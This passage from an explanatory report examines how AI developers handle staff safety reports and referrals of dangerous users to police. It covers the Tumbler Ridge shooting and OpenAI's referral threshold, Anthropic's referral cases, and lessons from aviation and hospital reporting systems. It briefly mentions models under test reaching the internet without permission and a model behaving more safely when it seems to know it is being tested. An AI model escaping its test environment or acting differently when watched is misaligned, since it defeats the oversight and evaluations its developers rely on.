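| Remedy | Judging one's own decision | Working for the person who made it | Defending the company | Profiting from a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of several recipients | Usually | Sometimes | Sometimes | No |
| Board committee | Usually | Yes, if no executive sits on it | No | Only if its members hold few shares |
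| Internal audit | Yes | Mostly | Partly | Not if auditors hold shares |
| Outside compliance review | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Partly, since the company pays |
| Independent adviser | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The adviser is the most independent recipient but has no power to act on the problem. Recipients nearer the top of the table have more power but also more to lose.

**Naming several recipients** is the easiest remedy to adopt, and both companies use it. It lets a reporter avoid a particular person, but only if the reporter knows whom to avoid. It also adds little if every recipient answers to the same chief executive.

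Non-executive directors on a board committee did not make the decision being reported and can overrule the people who did. But they have little time and depend on executives for information. They may also know about a problem without getting it fixed. Five people told Reuters that staff worries about OpenAI's security had reached its executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați. Problemele de securitate dezvăluite*. The worries included overly broad access to internal documents and weak checks on software tools.

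According to one source, OpenAI moved about a quarter of the engineers who run its production systems to security work in August 2026. The directors may have pushed for this, or the attack on Hugging Face the month before may have prompted it. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems with restricted access.

Anthropic's stock market listing helps a little, because US law requires a listed company's audit committee to give employees a way to complain anonymously about accounting. Anthropic's directors could use the same arrangement for safety complaints, though the law does not require it.

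In *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2023), Jonas Schuett proposed that AI developers set up internal audit teams, which are common in banks and other large companies. Internal auditors are employees who check whether the company manages risk effectively. They are independent of senior management and report directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Schuett suggested that they could also serve as a contact point for whistleblowers.

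The proposal relies on the three lines model, which divides work on risk among three groups. The people who build and release AI models manage the risks of their own work. Specialists in risk and compliance advise and challenge them. The auditors take no part in either job and tell the board how well both are done. Anthropic's officer approves releases, oversees the policy and receives complaints about it, so one person does work that the three lines model would divide among all three groups.

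Internal auditors could receive a complaint about the officer and would not be reviewing decisions they had approved. They could also look for patterns, such as an executive who rejects every complaint about launches. But they would still be employees, probably with shares, and a chief executive who controlled their budget or careers could undermine their independence. A developer would have trouble hiring people who understand both auditing and frontier models.

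Homewood and colleagues propose that an independent party examine whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They expect such reviews to improve compliance and give staff and the public more reason to trust the company. They also acknowledge that the reviews cost money, could leak secrets, and could damage the company's reputation if the findings are bad.

An annual reviewer comes too late to stop a release, but can examine the complaints that the officer dismissed and check whether anyone else looked at them. Reviewers also have a conflict of interest, because the company can hire someone more agreeable next time. Anthropic's policy addresses this for the external reviewers of its Risk Reports. The Trust must approve them, and their income must not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy does not apply these safeguards to the firm that conducts the annual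 compliance review, although that review is the most likely to uncover a mishandled complaint.

AIWI's Third Opinion is a service for insiders with questions about something they have seen. The insider and the service jointly choose independent experts, whom the insider then consults anonymously on a secure platform, without revealing confidential information. For example, an insider could ask whether a developer should delay a release if a model behaves much more safely when it appears to know it is being tested.

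Consulting outside experts suits insiders who doubt their own judgement and don't trust anyone at work to answer honestly, because the experts have no stake in a product launch. However, the answer may depend on details that the insider has to leave out. The experts also cannot open an investigation, so the insider still has to take the concern to someone inside the company or to a regulator.

Asking an outsider for advice also carries some risk. OpenAI counts unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct, and an employee who has followed the dispute over the three fired researchers may hesitate to ask even a carefully worded question.

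### Whether outsiders can judge a safety concern

The more independent remedies all face the objection that outsiders lack the technical context to judge a safety concern. OpenAI's policy makes a similar point, describing the evaluation of such concerns as "a high context endeavor". For example, a sudden jump in a model's score on a biology test can look alarming even when the cause is that the answers leaked into its training data. A director or auditor who lacked this context might delay a harmless model, or might accept a reassuring explanation that a specialist would recognise as nonsense.

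The objection is a good reason not to let outsiders decide technical questions alone, but a weaker reason to give insiders the whole process, because receiving and tracking a report requires much less expertise than judging it. Someone with no training in machine learning can record when the report arrived, make sure the person who answers it did not make the decision in question, insist on a written explanation, and tell the board if none comes.

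OpenAI already divides the work in roughly this way. Compliance tracks each concern, brings in subject experts, makes sure they consider it promptly and reports back to the employee. The remaining weakness is that the experts chosen may have conflicts of interest themselves. Compliance could exclude anyone who had worked on the launch, or ask another team for a second opinion. At a small developer, or for a very new technique, there may be nobody else suitable to ask.

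The company could then consult outside experts. They lack context partly because developers do not share it, but a company can give them access. KJZZ reports that after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, examine its internal records. Anthropic asks the outside reviewers of its Risk Reports to comment within 30 days. That is too long for a concern raised a week before a launch, so a developer that wanted an outside opinion in time would have to choose the experts, and agree on what they may see, before anyone complained.

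## When staff want to report a user to the police

Most internal reports stay inside the company. If a user seems likely to hurt someone, the developer may instead pass information about the user to the police or another authority, which is called a referral. In the best-known case, some OpenAI employees wanted a referral, but the company decided against it, and the user later killed eight people.

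### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025 Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, spent several days describing gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's automated system flagged the account for human review, and about a dozen employees discussed it. According to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, some of them thought the threat might be real and wanted the Canadian authorities to know. Others doubted that the messages met the legal and internal standards for involving the police. OpenAI banned the account and told nobody outside the company.

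Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but it missed her. On 10 February 2026 she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school, and finally herself. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then gave it to the police.

The Wall Street Journal revealed the June debate later that month. In a letter dated 23 April, quoted by SOFX, Sam Altman told the town he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "grossly insufficient".

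### Who made the decision

Accounts of the Journal's report differ on who decided not to alert the police. Fortune (2026) wrote that the dozen employees debated the matter and made the decision themselves. But according to 444's *Hónapokkal azelőtt, hogy a 18 éves kanadai lövöldöző megölt nyolc embert* (2026), a detailed Hungarian summary, some employees urged the company's leaders to contact the police and the leaders refused. Futurism's *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident* gives the same account and adds that OpenAI's spokesperson did not dispute it. The leaders therefore probably made the decision, and Fortune seems to have oversimplified the story.

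It is less clear which leaders made the decision. Lawsuits filed in September 2026 allege that the global affairs team under Chris Lehane, which handles public relations, overruled the safety staff, and that Altman approved the decision. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told NPR that Lehane had no part in it and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon himself. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes his denial at length but does not identify who made the decision.

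It is also uncertain how many employees wanted to call the police. The plaintiffs' lawyers refer to two reviewers, while the mother of an injured girl has said that 12 employees pressed to call them. She may have counted everyone in the discussion. It is safer to say "some" employees, as the Journal did.

### The lawsuits

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in California in April 2026. Thirty students and staff from the school followed with their own lawsuits on 2 September, and Eby blamed those lawsuits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the school district sued later that month. Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI* lists their claims as negligence, aiding and abetting a mass shooting, and selling a defective product.

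By November there were 41 suits. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss them, arguing that the US Constitution protects chatbot conversations as speech and that it had no duty to warn the police. One plaintiff had compared the company to a psychotherapist, who in California can have a duty to protect people a patient threatens. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. It also said that none of the user's more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That point could matter even if the court accepted the comparison, because California's rule for therapists concerns threats against reasonably identifiable victims.

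On 3 December the judge ordered the release of the chat logs, which OpenAI had wanted sealed, with narrow redactions for material such as advice on making weapons. CityNews' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes the judge's description of a user "who identified herself as a minor struggling with mental health issues". The magazine Mother Jones had already published what it said were some of the conversations, but the fuller record should help outsiders judge how alarming the June messages were. On 17 December the judge is due to hear OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia.

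### A "credible and imminent" risk

The software detected the problem, reviewers recognised that it might be serious, and their concern reached people with the authority to act. The process failed when OpenAI decided whether to refer the account to the police. Its rule allowed a referral only for "a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others", and the company concluded that the account did not meet that standard.

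The shooting came eight months later. If Van Rootselaar had no definite plan in June, OpenAI may have applied its rule correctly, in which case the rule itself was flawed. A person can be dangerous for months before an attack is imminent, and by then the developer may not be watching. Banning the account made this more likely, because it ended the conversations in which a plan might have appeared and left OpenAI dependent on detecting her next account.

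The company also seems to have treated the decision as final. It could have scheduled the case for review a month later, searched for new accounts by the same person, or asked a threat assessment specialist for a second opinion. It could have done any of these without calling the police on the evidence it had in June.

An employee who disagreed had few options. Under OpenAI's reporting policy at the time, complaints about policy decisions went back to the team responsible for the subject. Calling the police without permission would have meant disclosing a customer's private conversations, and whistleblower laws mostly protect reports about an employer's conduct, not a customer's.

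US privacy law may explain some of the caution. The Stored Communications Act restricts when certain online services can disclose messages. It lets them tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. A lawyer who thought the act applied would want evidence of urgency. But in the December ruling, the judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the act covers ChatGPT.

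The province claims in its lawsuit that one phone call could have prevented the shooting. This is possible but far from certain. Local police had already visited the home several times over mental health concerns and had once temporarily removed guns from it. They might have treated a referral as another mental health concern, or it might have prompted them to check whether guns were back in the house.

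### The meeting about ten cases

OpenAI staff also argued about the general threshold for reporting users to the police at a meeting in the summer of 2025. The meeting took place before the shooting, but the public learned of it afterwards. The Wall Street Journal first reported it on 2 May 2026, in an article by Georgia Wells based on people familiar with the matter. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* gives a detailed summary.

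Staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal reviewed about ten cases to work out when OpenAI should contact the police. The company was then making about 15 to 30 referrals a year. The investigators wanted many more, while the lawyers, reportedly echoing views Altman had expressed internally, argued for more privacy. OpenAI has said that reporting too readily can do harm, for instance by distressing a young person and their family when officers turn up unannounced.

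Two of the cases OpenAI staff discussed involved teenagers:

- In Tennessee, OpenAI had alerted the police to a teenager whose chats looked like preparation for an attack on a school.
- It did not report a boy in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates, and who uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of his school.

As far as the employees know, the Texas boy has not hurt anyone. That does not settle whether OpenAI was right, because luck also affects how a decision turns out. A fair test of the rule would look at what the users of all the accounts it let through went on to do, but the public hears about very few of them.

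In most of the cases described earlier, employees had a higher threshold for reporting than their employer would have wanted. Here the investigators' threshold was lower than their employer's. They had already spoken up, so encouraging staff to do so would not have changed the outcome.

### What OpenAI changed

On 26 February 2026, two days after Canadian ministers met OpenAI executives in Ottawa, the company's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon (O'Leary, 2026). She said OpenAI had made its criteria for referring users to the police more flexible "several months ago". A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can treat the risk as imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help with difficult cases. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June.

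If the criteria changed before the shooting, OpenAI might have found the account again by applying the new ones to people it had recently banned. O'Leary does not mention any such search. When a developer lowers its threshold, it should probably recheck the most worrying cases it decided not to report under the old one, which would take much less work than reviewing every flagged account.

The words "imminent and credible" remain in the rule. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the process now works:

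1. Automated systems flag an account or conversation.
2. Trained reviewers read it in context and look for patterns over time. They can dismiss it, find a violation or send it for closer review.
3. If there are signs of serious real-world harm, investigators assess the risk using structured criteria.
4. OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

The third step is the most useful for cases like Tumbler Ridge because it lets staff investigate a threat before they know whether it is imminent. How well the process works depends largely on the structured criteria, which OpenAI has not published. The description also leaves open who makes the final decision and whether a reviewer can challenge it.

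OpenAI promised Canada a direct contact for the police, better detection of returning users and regular checks on how sensitive its automated filters are. In October it added that ChatGPT would be able to end conversations in which someone fixates on violence, and that repeated cases could lead to a temporary suspension.

Referrals seem to have risen sharply. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT teen safety*. The old rate of 15 to 30 a year works out to about four to eight a quarter. That older figure comes from unnamed sources and may count different things. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI gave no baseline of its own. The company plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027.

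The rule is different for child sexual abuse material, which US law requires companies to report when they find it. Possessing it is already a crime, so nobody has to predict what the user will do next. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the US centre that collects them, according to the company's page *Trust & transparency*.

### Anthropic's referrals

Anthropic uses a similar sequence of automated flags, human review and, in some cases, a call to the police. Its privacy policy allows disclosure when the company believes in good faith that disclosure is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to people or property. This is broader than OpenAI's rule because the harm does not have to be imminent, but it does not require Anthropic to disclose anything. In *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Brinsa (2026) objects that the company has not published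 who decides, how quickly, or at what threshold.

On Friday 14 August 2026, a user in San Francisco told Claude that he had bought a rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. The man said he had been joking, and by early September the police had not arrested him. An Anthropic spokesperson said the process had worked as intended, though a delay of more than three days seems long for a threat to kill a named person.

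In late September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" the local sheriff's office, and the next night she mentioned a new gun. Anthropic reported her, and deputies arrested her on a felony charge. She told investigators that she used Claude as a diary. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic reports Florida woman's Claude 'diary' threat to shoot up sheriff's office* also describes a Florida man whom OpenAI reported to the FBI for talking about killing his ex-girlfriend. He pleaded guilty to charges including written threats and received eight years' probation.

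Anthropic's transparency report for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police, but it does not count the referrals Anthropic makes on its own initiative. Outsiders learn about individual cases mainly through arrests and the press, so they miss any referral that the police looked at and dropped.

### Canada's response

Canada first responded with political pressure. Ministers summoned OpenAI to Ottawa, and the justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened legislation unless the company quickly changed its approach. After O'Leary's letter, Solomon complained that he had still not seen a detailed plan for carrying out OpenAI's promises, according to BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure*. He met Altman in early March and announced that OpenAI had agreed to further steps. By late April, Canada's AI Safety Institute was assessing the company's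 protocols, as CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooting victims' families suing ChatGPT parent company in California* (2026) reports. Other developers had not made the same commitments.

The federal government has since proposed an online safety law, Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Online Harms AI Audit* tested four chatbots against six of the bill's seven categories of harm, and about a third of the 420 attempts produced harmful content in full. These results are not evidence of whether a developer will tell anyone about a dangerous user. British Columbia has separately asked for changes to the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held accountable for crimes arising from their technology.

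A legal duty to report would take some of the decision away from the company. Bond cites Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and favours outside regulation because only those who profit from the technology now examine its safety systems. But legislators would face the same problem as OpenAI's staff in choosing a threshold, and a company that could be penalised for failing to report a user, but not for reporting one needlessly, would tend to report almost everyone.

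### Why most referrals may be mistaken

Real attackers are very rare among people who write about violence, so even careful reviewers will refer mostly harmless users. Suppose a developer flags 10,000 accounts and 10 of them belong to people who really would attack someone. A broad rule catches 8 of the 10 and wrongly refers 2% of the other 9,990, which is about 200 people. The share of referrals that are real threats is:

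8 ÷ (8 + 200) ≈ 4%

The reviewers correctly clear 98% of the harmless users, yet 96% of the people they refer are harmless. A narrower rule, such as one that requires an imminent attack, wrongly refers only 0.1% of harmless users but catches just 3 of the real threats.

| Rule | Real threats referred | Real threats missed | Harmless users referred | Share of referrals that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
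| Narrow | 3 | 7 | 10 | 23% |
| Broad | 8 | 2 | 200 | 4% |

The narrow rule looks more accurate to the police officer who receives the referrals, but it misses most of the attackers. The broad rule catches five more attackers but produces 190 more needless referrals, or 38 for each additional attacker caught. If the police could prevent only a quarter of those five attacks, there would be 152 more needless referrals for each attack prevented.

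All these numbers are invented. The total of 208 happens to be close to OpenAI's figure for the third quarter of 2026, but nobody outside the company knows how many accounts it flagged or how many of its referrals concerned real threats.

Whether 152 needless referrals are too many depends on how the police respond to each one. Most people would accept far more than 152 to prevent a school shooting if each took an officer ten minutes at a computer, but the answer is less obvious if each sends armed officers to a teenager's door.

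### Privacy and what the police do

People tell chatbots things they would not tell anyone else, including violent thoughts they have no intention of acting on. A novelist might describe a massacre in detail, and a frightened or angry teenager might want to talk about an urge instead of acting on it. If users expect a stranger to read their conversations and call the police, some will stop confiding in the chatbot. The developer would then miss the warning signs it hoped to find, along with the chance to steer those users towards help.

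Mistaken reports to the police can also do lasting damage. In Florida a written threat of a mass shooting can itself be a felony, so a report may lead to prosecution even if the person would never have carried out the threat. A visit from armed officers to someone in a mental health crisis can end in injury or death. These are strong reasons for OpenAI's lawyers to resist a rule that would require staff to report every violent fantasy.

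They are weaker reasons for a threshold as high as the one OpenAI used in June 2025, because much of the harm comes from how the police respond. Officers can check a referral against information the developer lacks, such as earlier visits to the address or guns registered there, before deciding how to respond.

The broad rule produces 208 referrals, made up of 8 real threats and 200 harmless users. Suppose the police already have a worrying record for 6 of the real threats and 10 of the harmless users. A search of their files would pick out 16 people, 6 of whom (38%) would be real threats. Officers could visit those 16 and either leave the other 192 alone or ask a mental health worker to contact the few who seemed to need it. The police would still miss two real threats, but 190 harmless people would avoid a visit. Van Rootselaar would probably have been among the 16, given the earlier visits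 and the removal of the guns.

The privacy argument still applies, because the police would have received private conversations from 200 harmless people and might keep them for years. The developer also cannot control what officers do. Some of its users live in countries where the police are violent or use such information against political opponents, so a threshold that is reasonable in British Columbia could be reckless there.

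A developer can still influence the response by sending only the relevant messages, stating how uncertain it is, and agreeing in advance with a police force on how officers will handle doubtful cases. OpenAI's new direct contact in Canada could serve this purpose. If officers also told the company which referrals proved justified, its staff could start to replace guesses about the error rate with real figures.

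## What makes reporting routine

Reporting is routine when people do it as an ordinary part of the job, without having to summon courage first. Six conditions seem to help: a short list of what staff must report, a process that takes little effort, protection for honest mistakes, a recipient outside the reporter's chain of command, a reply to every reporter, and visible changes as a result. AI developers publish almost nothing about how often their staff report, so most of the evidence comes from aviation, hospitals and large listed companies.

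### How the US aviation system works

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop on its way into Dulles airport in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), that airline told its own pilots about the incident, but no system existed for telling pilots at other airlines.

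The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, agreed to pay for such a system and asked the space agency NASA to run it. AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* reports that the FAA recognised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from trusting the programme. The system, called the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), opened in April 1976.

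Pilots, controllers, mechanics, cabin crew and anyone else with an interest can send NASA a report. An analyst who knows that branch of aviation reads it and removes anything that could identify the reporter. If the report points to a hazard, NASA alerts an organisation with the authority to deal with it. The most useful reports go into a public database, and some appear in a monthly newsletter. NASA's *ASRS Database Online* states that the agency does not verify the reports, so the organisation that gets the alert has to find out what happened.

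NASA now usually receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total. In February 2026, a quieter month, it received 8,846 reports, 69% of them from pilots, and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 246 reports. A developer that copied the system would have to accept that most reports lead to no immediate action, although together they may reveal a pattern.

Reporters also get limited immunity. The FAA may not use a report to punish the person who sent it, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. NASA passes those on with the name attached. The FAA may still learn of a mistake in some other way, for example from radar. In that case, according to an earlier FAA circular quoted in Rotor & Wing International, it can record a violation but will not impose a fine or suspension if certain conditions are met. The main ones are:

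- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the pilot is unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot guilty of another violation in the past five years.
- The pilot sent the report within 10 days.

Air Facts Journal explains that pilots who report online can print the confirmation page as proof that they met the deadline. They need their own proof because NASA deletes their names.

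AI developers could copy much of this, with some difficulties.

| Feature of the aviation system | What AI developers could do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| NASA, which cannot punish anyone, receives the reports | Set up one outside body to take reports from several companies | Reports may contain secrets about unreleased models |
| NASA removes identifying details | Have that body remove them before a company sees the report | On a team of five, the event itself may reveal who reported it |
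| The FAA waives penalties for honest mistakes reported within 10 days | Promise not to discipline staff for such mistakes | The company decides which mistakes were honest |
| NASA publishes reports and sends alerts | Circulate short accounts within and between companies | An account of a weakness could help attackers |

The events of 2026 make a good case for sharing reports between companies. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in late May, an OpenAI team saw models under test reaching the internet without permission. According to a critical letter to Anthropic from a member of Congress, Casar (2026), Anthropic's own incidents went back to April, but it began its review in July, only two days after OpenAI disclosed its failure. If OpenAI's staff had been able to send an anonymised account to other developers in May, Anthropic might have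 started looking nearly two months earlier.

A 10-day limit would be far too long when a model is attacking someone's computers. Developers would still need an emergency line, and would use the slower system for events that are already over.

### A short list with long examples

How much people learn from a list of things they must report, such as the US defence department's, may depend on the examples that come with it.

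In *Encouraging Organisational Information Security Incident Reporting*, Ballreich, Volkamer and colleagues (2023) tested several versions of a text telling employees to report security incidents. They gave each of 257 people in Germany a version with no examples of careless behaviour, short examples or long ones, then asked them to classify nine new scenarios as slightly negligent, grossly negligent, intentional or none of these. People who had read long examples still got only 5.2 of the nine right on average, compared with 4.7 for short examples and 4.5 for none. The difference between short examples and none was too small to be reliable.

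The researchers then had a German energy company with about 240 employees send the best version to its staff. Eight weeks later, 24 employees filled in a questionnaire. Nine said they always had to report an incident, which is what the researchers wanted. The other 15 thought the duty applied only above some threshold, although most of the 24 said they had read the text very carefully. The study was small and did not measure whether anyone reported more, but it suggests that people will add their own threshold if the text leaves room for one.

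At an AI developer, the list could include a model reaching a system outside its test environment, a safeguard switched off without recorded approval, and a required test missing before a release. Staff can recognise all of these without guessing at anyone's motives.

The list of events that staff must report should be a minimum. NASA accepts any incident that someone thought worth reporting, "regardless of how insignificant it may have appeared". A developer could likewise welcome reports of anything else, so that nobody assumes the company doesn't want to hear about a strange test result because it isn't on the list.

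### Finding the form and testing the hotline

Sue Evans and colleagues surveyed doctors and nurses at six hospitals in South Australia for *Attitudes and Barriers to Incident Reporting* (2006). Nearly all of them knew that their hospital had a reporting system, but only 43% of the doctors knew how to get a form, compared with 88% of the nurses. The doctors were also less likely to have ever filled one in (64% compared with 89%). Differences in training and professional habits probably explain part of that gap, but not knowing how to get a form makes reporting harder in any profession.

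An Anthropic employee was once asked in public how the company's anonymous hotline for reporting breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy worked, and tried to find it. They remembered that it existed but not the name of the internal link, and had to search a list. They then added several alternative names for the link so that the next person would find it faster. They stopped before sending anything, to avoid filing a nuisance report, so they tested only how to reach the hotline.

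In *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Eugene Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies by having inquiries about possible misconduct sent to them. About a fifth of the companies had a problem that impeded reporting, such as a disconnected phone line, a misdirected call or a bounced email. These companies could have had excellent written policies, and their directors might have taken the lack of calls as a sign that little was wrong.

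Soltes could use this test to see whether a hotline worked and how the company responded to an inquiry, but not whether the company would have investigated a real allegation well. Companies may put more effort into a detailed report from an employee than into a general question.

A developer can test its reporting channel more thoroughly than Soltes could because it can follow the report inside the company. Once a quarter, someone could file a realistic test report from a personal device without telling the people who handle reports. The company would learn how long it took to find the channel, get a reply and reach someone who could have acted. A few test reports should concern an executive, to check that they go to the right person. Staff should know that such tests happen, but the tests must not be so frequent that investigators assume a real report is a test.

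### Protection for honest mistakes

The person who knows most about a mistake is often the one who made it. *Barriers to Incident Reporting among Nurses* (Hamed and Konstantinidis, 2022) reviews interview-based research on why nurses do not report incidents. The barrier cited most often was fear of negative consequences. Nurses also described inadequate reporting systems, a culture of blame, too little feedback, and too little training in what counts as an error. Only five studies from 921 records met the review's criteria, so it is better evidence that these barriers exist than of how much each one reduces reporting.

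A ban on retaliation does not fully remove the fear of punishment, because a company can still punish employees for the mistakes they report. Suppose an engineer gives an AI agent a password that opens more systems than the agent needs, and it deletes another team's files. The engineer may have broken a security rule, and a promise not to retaliate for reporting the incident doesn't stop the company from enforcing that rule.

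The company could promise not to discipline anyone for an inadvertent mistake that they report quickly. Ballreich and colleagues considered recommending that employers rule out all penalties, which would probably encourage the most reports. They instead recommended sparing only people who had been slightly negligent, since employers were unlikely to give up the power to punish repeated and serious carelessness. The FAA also limits its protection, excluding deliberate violations and people with a recent record of violations.

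The promise works only if people can predict whether it will cover them. If a rule protects "reasonable" mistakes, the engineer has to guess what a manager will consider reasonable. Publishing examples would help, and so would letting someone outside the engineer's team decide doubtful cases.

### A recipient with no stake in the answer

The people who read the reports at NASA are also independent. They are retired controllers and mechanics, and active or retired pilots, but they are not allowed to have a continuing job with the FAA, an airline or a similar organisation. This combination of experience and independence partly answers the objection that outsiders cannot understand a technical report.

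Researchers who have left AI developers could do the same work, though many still own shares in their old employer and would have to sell them first. Their knowledge would also go out of date faster than a retired pilot's. A shared reporting body might therefore need to employ them only for the first few years after they leave, and to pay them enough that they aren't hoping to be hired back.

### Replies and visible changes

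Lack of feedback was the barrier that staff named most often in the South Australian survey, where 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses agreed that it discouraged them. Even with a reply as short as "we knew about this and fixed it on Tuesday", the reporter knows that someone read the report, and can object if the fix was for a different problem.

A visible change can persuade people who have never reported anything to report, whereas a reply reaches only one person. NASA says its reporters considerably influenced the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans unnecessary conversation during critical parts of a flight. It also says that early reports partly led to the system that warns pilots of a possible collision. The newsletter, which prints excerpts from reports, typically receives more than 1.5 million reads a year. NASA acknowledges that nobody can know how many accidents these efforts have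 prevented.

AI developers already make changes after staff notice something, as OpenAI did when it built new tests for its long-task model. To encourage more reports, a company should tell staff when a colleague's observation has led to a change. An internal bulletin could describe what someone noticed, what the company did and how long it took, without naming anyone. It should include some reports of concerns that turned out to be harmless, since people are most embarrassed to send those.

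### Why a rising count is ambiguous

If these conditions work, the number of reports should rise. To a director who sees only the total, this can look like a company in trouble. The total depends on three things:

reports = events × share noticed × share reported

Suppose a developer has 200 events worth reporting in a year. Staff notice 40% of them and report 25% of those. The next year, the company improves its safeguards, trains its staff and starts answering every report.

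| | Events | Share noticed | Share of those reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 200 | 40% | 25% | 20 |
| Second year, after improvements | 150 | 60% | 50% | 45 |
| Second year, if staff lose trust instead | 300 | 40% | 10% | 12 |

After the improvements, events fall by a quarter and reports more than double. In the last row, events rise by half and reports fall by 40%. A director who rewarded managers for having few reports would prefer the last row, and managers would soon learn to discourage reporting.

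The formula is a simplification, since several people may report the same event and some reports are mistaken. The Air Charter Safety Foundation, which runs a reporting programme for private and charter aviation, received 2,079 reports about 1,458 events in 2025, according to its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*.

The foundation has also had trouble interpreting a decline in reports during 2025. It suggested that flying might have become safer, that the season might have had an effect, or that fewer people might be taking part. AIN (2025), an aviation news service, thought lower participation might be the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month. In its annual overview, the foundation took the decline as an encouraging sign but promised to check for "reporting fatigue". ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2026) concludes more cautiously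 that the data can show where risk is concentrated but not how much risk has changed.

Amy Edmondson's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996) describes the same problem in hospitals. She studied eight nursing units at two hospitals and expected well-led teams to make fewer drug errors. Over six months, investigators collected data on errors from patients' charts and from staff, while a separate survey asked staff about their manager and team. Units with better leadership and working relationships had higher recorded error rates, and the highest rate was about ten times the lowest.

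Edmondson suspected that the better-led teams were more willing to talk about their errors. A research assistant who knew neither the error rates nor the survey results then observed the units and interviewed staff. People tended to discuss mistakes openly in units with high error rates and were more afraid of blame in units with low rates. This supports Edmondson's explanation, but eight units are too few to rule out that some of the well-led teams really made more errors.

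Some evidence from larger companies suggests that a high number of reports can be a good sign. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million internal reports from over 900 listed US companies, using data from NAVEX, the hotline provider that Anthropic uses. Companies with more reports than expected for their kind of business later faced fewer lawsuits and lower government fines. In a summary for *Harvard Business Review*, they linked a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, a fairly large difference between companies, to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years.

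Reports may have helped these companies fix problems before anyone sued. But a well-run company might both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits for other reasons, so the study does not prove that extra reports prevent lawsuits. It is stronger evidence against treating a high number of reports as a sign of failure, because if more reports mainly meant more wrongdoing, the companies with the most reports should have had more lawsuits.

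A developer can learn more by comparing reports with events it discovers in another way. Suppose automated monitors find 40 events in a year, staff report 30, and 12 appear on both lists. Staff therefore reported 12 of the 40 events that the monitors found, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all events, the true total is about:

30 ÷ 0.3 = 100

The two lists contain 58 different events between them, so about 42 others are on neither. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. The method assumes that the monitors and the staff find events independently, but both are more likely to catch the obvious ones, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. The 30% is still more useful than the raw count, because a company can track whether it rises.

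### Asking in an open channel

The Anthropic employee who went looking for the hotline added that they would not really use it. Instead, they would post in whichever channel seemed most suitable on Slack, the company's messaging system. This would usually be a channel that all staff could read, or a private one for restricted projects. They said that people occasionally did this just to check something, and that the company would welcome more serious reports too.

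A question in an open channel takes about a minute to write, and colleagues can see that someone has asked it and whether anyone has answered. This helps with two of the causes of silence described earlier. People who were waiting for someone else to speak can see whether anyone has, and junior researchers can see that more experienced people ask basic questions. Asking becomes normal if the answers are polite and useful.

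The account comes from one employee who seems comfortable at the company and was defending it in a public discussion. A new employee, or one whose visa depends on the job, may not feel as comfortable. An open channel is also a poor place to accuse a manager who reads it. A single sarcastic answer there could discourage everyone who sees it.

Open channels suit irregularities and questions about rules much better than accusations. The company could make sure a post counts as a report by assigning someone to read the channel, find a person to deal with each question, and post the outcome.

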